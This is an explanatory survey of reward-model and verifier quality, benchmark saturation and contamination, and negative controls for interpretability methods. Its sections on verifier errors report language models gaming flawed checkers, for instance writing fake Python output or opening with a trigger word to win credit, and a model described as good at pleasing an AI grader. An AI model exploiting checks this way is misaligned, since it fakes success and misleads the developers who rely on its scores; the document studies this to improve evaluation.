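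The proxy's gain per metre drops from 1.12 to 0.5 at the wall, which can serve as a warning. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle the developer believes could lie between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the room, the angle is about 38 degrees and the threshold is about 0.69, so the walker stops at the wall.

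The rule prevented a fall in true reward in all of their experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of world, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward in the room had risen by 0.2 for each metre north, the walker would have stopped at the same wall and lost the rest of the gain. The rule also fails if the developer's estimate of θ is too small, and estimating θ requires some knowledge of the true reward.

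### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can fail as a teacher even when it ranks every answer correctly. In the invoice example, only the order of the scores mattered, because the company picked the highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates these two properties.

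*Accuracy* is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. *Reward variance* is the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers the chatbot currently tends to give, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers drawn at random. A reward model can therefore have low reward variance even if it gives extreme scores to answers the chatbot almost never produces.

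To see why low variance slows learning, suppose each possible answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes that answer more likely. Training changes each number at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score).

If every likely answer scores close to the average, the second factor is nearly zero for all of them. An unlikely answer may score far above the average, but its first factor is tiny. The training objective is therefore almost flat around the chatbot's current behaviour.

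The slope could in principle steepen quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because low variance also limits how fast the slope can change. Their result applies to language models in general, not only to this simple kind. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

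#### Two reward models and three answers

Suppose a chatbot almost always gives one of three answers, each equally often. From the worst answer to the best, reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so it ranks the best two in the wrong order.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, from worst answer to best | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 |
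| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average score | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Reward variance | 0.000067 | 0.127 |
| Variance^(−1/3) | 24.7 | 2.0 |

B's variance is 1,900 times A's, so the lower bound on training time is about 12 times as high for A as for B. Stretching A's scores to a standard scale would not help if both models already use the full range on other, very rare answers. The bound leaves out terms that depend on the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network's sensitivity to changes in its parameters, so the figures 24.7 and 2.0 are not numbers of training steps. It is also only a minimum, so training with B may still be slow.

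In this case, if the true values of the answers are 0, 0.5 and 1, the formula for the simple chatbot gives an initial rise in true reward 35 times as fast under B as under A. But B scores the middle answer highest, so if training continues long enough without a penalty, the chatbot will always give that answer. Its true reward will then be 0.5, the same as the average it started with, whereas under A its true reward will slowly approach 1.

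Razin and colleagues prove a more extreme version. For any starting chatbot of the simple kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training gets there much sooner. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others, which it ranks wrongly. With a thousand possible answers, its accuracy can be 0.2% or less. The theorem assumes that the chatbot has some chance of giving the good answer at the start. The smaller that chance, the higher the theorem's upper limit on training time with the inaccurate model.

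A reward model's accuracy still affects where training ends. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, however close together its scores are.

#### What happened in training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of answers from the chatbot and a public collection. They also made a "squeezed" version of the true reward, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

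| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on the public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% chatbot answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

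The squeezed reward improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on one of the proxies even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

After one pass of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true reward. The negative sign is due in large part to the choice of only six reward models, one of which was deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow to train with. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

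A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several smaller chatbots. The best reward model differed between chatbots. One reward model had the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark, but its rewards had the highest variance for every chatbot. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in true reward, so a developer who chose it for its variance would have trained a chatbot quickly towards the wrong goal.

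### Why equal marks teach nothing

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a key or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A common way to train on its marks is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised. The model answers each question several times, and the method compares each mark with the others in the group:

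advantage = (mark − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and each answer gets a score of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. If all eight get the same score, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If four are accepted, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1, which is the strongest total signal a group of eight can give. If only one is accepted, it gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4.

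The verifier in this example makes no mistakes, but a question can still stop being informative because the model has learned to answer it. When the model gets a question right half the time, all eight marks are the same in fewer than 1% of groups. When it gets the question right 95% of the time, they are the same in 66% of groups.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, explains that DAPO (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which all the answers have the same mark. Training on these groups would be wasted because they provide no signal. But the filter cannot distinguish eight right answers from eight wrong ones that the verifier marked as right.

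Unlike equal marks, random marks produce large advantages on nearly every question, because if a coin toss decides each mark, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both marks. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to benefit, and the advantages cancel out on average.

### Which verifier errors a model can exploit

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how far a verifier can err before GRPO stops working. They summarise its quality as

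J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A perfect verifier has J = 1, while one that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0. In the mathematical model, the share of wrong answers falls when J is positive, does not change systematically when J is zero, and grows when J is negative. As long as J stays positive and training can continue indefinitely, noise in the verifier affects only how fast the share of wrong answers falls.

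Gupta and Joshi checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with artificial noise added to the marks. Accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign of J predicted. When training was limited, noise still lowered the final accuracy, which was 20.8% with clean marks. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6% when most were wrong answers marked right.

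The model assumes that the verifier's errors do not depend on what the answer contains. If they do, a language model in training can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true reward. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier and used it to train two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

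Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a verifier that rejected right answers written in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy rose and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the models had gamed the verifier to the point where it accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all scores were then equal, which left the models little to learn from.

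The outcome also depended on how the error interacted with the task. In one case the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". A model could begin with that word and still do the arithmetic, so it kept some of its skill and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write text resembling Python code and make up the output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

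The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results, since a verifier that accepted very few wrong answers at the start could still cause a collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at first and how much reward it then brought. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion across the studies they surveyed, but add that the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

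### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. They also report gains of 15 points or more from rewarding incorrect answers. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers often produced no gains in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

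A coin-toss reward has J = 0, so in Rad and colleagues' model it should teach nothing. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect of random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word or symbol. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argued that random updates therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training on spurious rewards.

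Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found clipping too weak to explain the gains. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of the words and symbols, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off, and sometimes declined when they left it on. They also saw gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy in 100 steps. Its training then became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply.

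Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random marks. Suppose n of a group of G answers are right. With correct marks, the right answers together score n(G − n)/G more than they would if each got the group average. With 16 answers, that is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Random marks remove all of this advantage on average, so a model that is usually right loses less. The calculation helps explain why strong models are more stable under random marks, but not why they improve, since no advantage remains on average.

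Another possibility is that the model had seen the test questions before, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's main evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

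The gains largely vanished on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. These questions were new, which fits the memory explanation, but they were also harder, which fits Chen and colleagues' account. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a more basic doubt about *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers by comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardised ones. If a starting score is too low, part of the gain only makes up the difference. They argue that training should at least beat what the original model can do with a better prompt.

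*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the questions can supply information that the reward lacks. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. On this account, a prompt can draw out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

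The cause is still disputed, and there may be more than one. None of the explanations requires the random marks to carry information about which answers are right. The gain came from the model, the training method or the benchmark, so a developer who took it as proof of a good reward would have been mistaken. Developers would catch this mistake by comparing each new reward with a random one on several families of models, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

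### What the training curves look like

Gaming and an uninformative reward usually produce different pairs of curves.

| Kind of reward | Proxy score during training | True reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Rises | Rises |
| Gamed | Rises | Often rises at first, then stalls or falls |
| Constant or nearly constant | Flat | Flat |
| Random | Flat | Usually flat, though some models' benchmark scores rose |

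Developers can normally see only the proxy score during training. They can tell at once if it stays flat, but if a model is gaming it, training looks successful until someone measures the true reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models learned to solve logic puzzles under a checker with a loophole. The proxy and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10.

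A flat curve may signal a problem, but it doesn't show the cause. The tasks may be too hard, or the training settings may be wrong. A curve that stays near zero suggests that the model is learning little. One that rises and then stays near the maximum can mean either that the model has mastered the task or that it has found an answer the verifier always accepts. With Egashira and colleagues' lenient verifier, the curve rose and stayed near the maximum while the model was still getting many sums wrong.

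A proxy can also rise while the true reward barely changes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang in which a model trained on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The model received credit for these errors but did not learn to make more of them. The faulty tests added 8.37 points to the training score but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20 points.

Occasional measurements of the true reward can reveal gaming, but preventing it may require many measurements. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, doing so every ten steps was enough to delay learning that would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

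## Benchmark records over time

Developers have only a public benchmark's record to go on, because nobody can swap in a perfect verifier every second step. The record is the scores that successive models have reached over months or years, usually on a public ranking called a leaderboard. It can show that the benchmark no longer separates the best models, but it is much less useful for finding out why.

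### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 60 text-only benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that large developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They added others that researchers often cite or that filled gaps in the sample, such as tests in several languages.

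A benchmark is *saturated* if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models tie well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only *stagnated*. For example, a benchmark on which the top five models all score 30% has stagnated, and a better model may break the tie. If all five score 99%, a better model has almost no room to score higher.

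Their index compares the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between first and fifth place measured in standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between two such scores on a test with m questions. If first and fifth place tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

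A statistician would normally set m to n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

This choice matters a great deal. Suppose the best model scores 0.95 on 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 0.93.

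| Questions counted (m) | Standard error | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.336 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 31.6 (square root of 1,000) | 0.060 | 0.34 | 0.89 | High |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 1.88 | 0.03 | Low |

The scores are the same in every row. Switching from √n to n raises the index to the power √n, here about 32, which turns 0.89 into 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch for all their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore fairly good for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated.

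A benchmark with a low index may still fail to separate the models. The benchmark in the last row is in the "low" category, but its R is 1.88, just below the 1.96 needed to distinguish the first and fifth models under the usual 95% test.

The formula also has no term for the ceiling. Top scores of 0.22 and 0.20 on 1,000 questions give an index of 0.96, while scores of 0.95 and 0.93 give only 0.89. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as near it. They acknowledge that a high index at a low score reflects the limits of current models rather than a finished task. In their terms, the index measures stagnation, and a reader has to look at the scores to see whether the benchmark is also saturated.

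### What the 60 records show

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The share rose with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects.

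The effect of test size is partly built into the index. With top scores of 0.95 and 0.93, a 100-question test gets an index of 0.97 and a 10,000-question test gets 0.70. The regression is therefore weak evidence for the advice to write more questions, though the advice is sound because larger tests measure small differences more precisely.

Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with private test questions to last longer, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. They found no meaningful difference and warn against relying on secrecy alone. But the comparison could have missed a large benefit, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private and reclassifying one as saturated or unsaturated would move that group's saturation rate by 25 points. Saturation rates were also similar for the 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks, a more informative comparison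 because both groups are larger.

Expert curation looked more helpful, as expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. A few, including the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated models after years of use. But such benchmarks can still saturate abruptly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) surveyed four leading models in August 2026 and found a best reported score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's third version. The following month, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Reported scores also depend on the prompts and software used with a model, as Agarwal and Jain point out, so the jump may not be entirely due to the model.

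### Which questions separate models

An average score doesn't show how much each question contributes to a comparison. Test theory, the study of how exams measure people, starts from the fact that a question can't distinguish between candidates if they all pass it or all fail it. If a share p of candidates pass, the variance of their marks on that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when half of them pass.

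The same arithmetic gives the number of pairs of candidates that a question separates. Ten models form 45 pairs. A question that five of them pass separates 25 pairs, one that nine pass separates nine, and one that all ten pass separates none. For the same reason, models learned nothing from equal marks in group-based training.

A useful question needs high variance, but high variance is not enough, since a question that models pass by coin toss also has a variance of 0.25. *Item discrimination* measures whether better models are more likely to pass a question. A simple version ranks the models by total score and subtracts the bottom half's pass rate from the top half's. With ten models, if four of the top five pass a question and one of the bottom five does, its discrimination is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the coin-toss question, it is about zero. A clearly negative value means that weaker models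 do better than stronger ones, which is often a sign of a wrong answer key.

The pass rate also limits how high discrimination can go. If nine of ten models pass, discrimination is highest when the one failure is in the bottom half, which gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A benchmark near its ceiling can therefore do little to distinguish models. If five models each score at least 95%, all five must pass at least 75% of the questions, so at most a quarter of the benchmark can distinguish any of them from the others.

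### Signs of an uninformative score

Four signs in a benchmark's own record suggest that it has stopped being informative:

- The top scores are compressed into a narrow range.
- The ranking changes when someone runs the benchmark again.
- Long stretches pass with no accepted improvement.
- Models that tie on the benchmark come apart on other measures.

Compression is the easiest to see, but leaderboard averages can exaggerate it. If the model with 930 right answers out of 1,000 fails the same 50 questions as the model with 950, plus 20 more, then every question on which they differ favours the stronger model. If the models were equally good, that would be as unlikely as a coin landing heads 20 times in a row. If they fail different questions, 70 favour the stronger model and 50 the weaker, a split that luck could plausibly produce. The averages are the same in both cases, so distinguishing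 them requires the question-by-question results.

Rankings change less often on longer tests. Suppose two models have true pass rates of 95% and 93%, every question is equally hard, and a coin toss settles ties. Two successive runs would rank the models differently about 40% of the time on a 100-question test and about 6% of the time on a 1,000-question test. A stable ranking does not prove that the higher-ranked model is better, because a model that gives the same answers every time will keep its place even if it got there through a lucky choice of questions. Few benchmark papers let readers check for these problems. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

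Noise alone would produce long stretches without a new record. If all models on a leaderboard were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the tenth entrant would have a one in ten chance of setting a record and the hundredth one in a hundred. The first ten would set about 2.9 records on average, counting the first entry, and the next ninety about 2.3. An occasional new record is therefore poor evidence of progress. A stretch without records can also begin immediately, as it did in some AI agents' research runs where the metric started at its ceiling.

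Models that roughly tie on one measure can differ on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied. But Hong reports that when Epoch AI tested the two models on its own staff's work and staff graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

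In an earlier comparison, by contrast, the index's components distinguished two models that the graded work did not. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the previous leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65% on the graded work. Their overall index scores were also close, at 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the index's components, Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Two models can get similar composite scores because they are alike or because their different strengths cancel out.

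If the two rounds of graded work are comparable, OpenAI's model gained roughly eight points on the index between them but did not improve on the graded work. Mowshowitz (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that is very good at pleasing an AI grader. The 17-point gap is also uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention in *The Epoch Brief*. Two tasks on which one model met every requirement and the other met none would account for a gap of 18 points.

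Agarwal and Jain report that the Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, so no model could beat it by more than 1.4 points. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, it scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain also note that none of the leading developers they surveyed still reports a MATH-500 score, so the strongest models are now missing from that benchmark's record.

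### What a plateau can mean

Scores on a benchmark may stop rising because the models have solved the task, the remaining questions are faulty, leaked answers have brought all the models to a similar level, or the models have stopped improving. The curve can look the same in each case, but the right response is different.

One good reason to drop a task from a benchmark is that models can now do it. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, which is better evidence that the model can do the job than its high score was.

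#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark of programming ability, had both faulty questions and leaked answers. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark.

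The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so they would reject a correct solution that had no function by that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

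These percentages imply about 82 flawed problems. A model that failed these and solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The tests could therefore have caused the plateau even if the models were still improving quickly.

Some models nevertheless passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI counted 31 that GPT-5.2 had solved, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain of the previous six months. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the software version that introduced it. The model had evidently learned from the projects' public code and release notes.

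OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI also checked for that. The company concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on, and it stopped reporting the scores.

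The leak changed what the flawed problems measured. If a problem's tests reject good solutions and every model fails, its scores have zero variance and can't distinguish between models. Once some models have seen the original fix, those that remember it can pass. The variance then rises, but the scores measure exposure to the answer.

Such faults are not rare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch gave the same label to three of the four other benchmarks it reached a verdict on in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart.

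#### Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark records can also stay flat because the models are too weak for the test. In the early 2025 paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored 8% on the full set, partly because the makers had removed questions that leading models could already answer. If five models each score at most 8%, together they answer at most 40% of the questions correctly, so at least 60% of the exam can't distinguish between them.

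The questions became informative as the models improved. By August 2026, the scores in Agarwal and Jain's survey ranged from 11.2% for Sarvam-105B to 64.7% for Claude Opus 5, with the mid-sized model Inkling at 46.0%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The later scores are for models with tools, so some of the rise since early 2025 comes from the tools.

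The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were too low and too close together to be useful for comparing models, but within two years the exam could tell them apart. A tie near the bottom of a benchmark can therefore be worth waiting out, whereas a tie near the top usually calls for a new benchmark. Scores that level off in between are harder to interpret. If scores on Humanity's Last Exam level off at 85%, the scores alone won't be enough to tell whether the remaining 15% of the questions are too hard or have wrong answers in the key.

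Evidence from outside a benchmark can rule out some explanations for a plateau. For example, a general halt in progress would be a poor explanation for a plateau in late 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the independent evaluator METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. But a particular skill can stall while others improve, so this evidence does not settle why scores on any one benchmark have stopped rising.

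### Clear rankings on the wrong property

A benchmark may show none of the four signs and still be a bad guide. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scores did not plateau, and for most of that time the models' scores were well separated.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the problems to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

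The pass rate might have raised suspicion if anyone had known about the broken problems. A rate of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 problems. Even by the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the same count, only about 30 problems were broken mainly because their tests were loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 others whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were misleading or incomplete. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it. OpenAI had already found some leaked answers in SWE-Bench Pro when it first recommended the benchmark, though far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

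Item discrimination would not reliably expose such a problem, because it measures how well each question agrees with the total score. If the total mostly reflects memory, the questions that depend most on memory will have the highest discrimination, so a designer who selects questions by discrimination will make the benchmark worse.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 sound problems and 40 that a model can pass only by remembering the published fix. Model X solves 40 of the sound problems and remembers 35 fixes, for a score of 75. Model Y solves 50 of the sound problems and remembers 5 fixes, for a score of 55. Repeating the test would give X the same 20-point lead, although Y is better at programming.

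## Tests of a score on inputs that should fail

Even when a benchmark's record looks good, anyone can test the score directly with a *negative control*, an input known to lack the intended property, and see whether the score drops. In the invoice example, the company could write a fifth program that prints random amounts in the correct layout. The layout checker would give it 8, the same as the other four, and the company would learn within minutes that the checker can't distinguish a working program from a useless one.

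A good control resembles the real candidates in everything except the intended property. A lower score on the control shows only that the score responds to some difference between them, which may not be the intended property. If the company had tried a blank page instead, the mark would have dropped because a blank page has no layout, and the company might have kept the checker.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous control from neuroscience. Researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions, so similar findings in living people needed much better statistics.

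### Networks with random weights

In neural network research, the closest equivalent to a dead salmon is a network with random weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so such a network has learned nothing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's classification. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, until nothing learned was left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal during this process. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed, while simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change.

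The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a network. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so people judging by eye can easily approve of these maps.

The result also depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With a method called integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. But each point on these maps has a positive or negative value, and when the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

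*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome also depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whether or not the network has learned anything. Its experiments used images containing two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

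#### Reading the inside of a language model

Similar tests have raised doubts about *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to study a language model's internals. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. To score a feature automatically, they have a language model describe it from passages where it is active, then test how accurately a language model can use that description to predict where else it is active. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher interpretability score.

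Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

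A harsher control did bring the scores down almost to chance. Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced its input with fresh random numbers at every word, so that no word had a consistent representation. The score therefore does measure something, and the features suggest that it is how easily they can be described. In a random network, a feature may respond only to the word "trainers" or only to "papers", which makes it very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in the random ones they did not, so this simple measure distinguished trained models from random ones where the interpretability score could not.

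A random network may not be a truly bad input here. Heap and colleagues accept that it may preserve structure already in the text, in which case the autoencoder may be describing that structure correctly. The mistake would then be to treat a high score as evidence of something the model has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. On average, these partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding given concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

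Many of these close results come from a version that was only partly random, in which training could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, leaving considerable room for learning. When the directions stayed completely random, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 79% when partly random and 85% when fully trained. This measure therefore does distinguish fully trained autoencoders from those with completely random directions, though less than one would hope.

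Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

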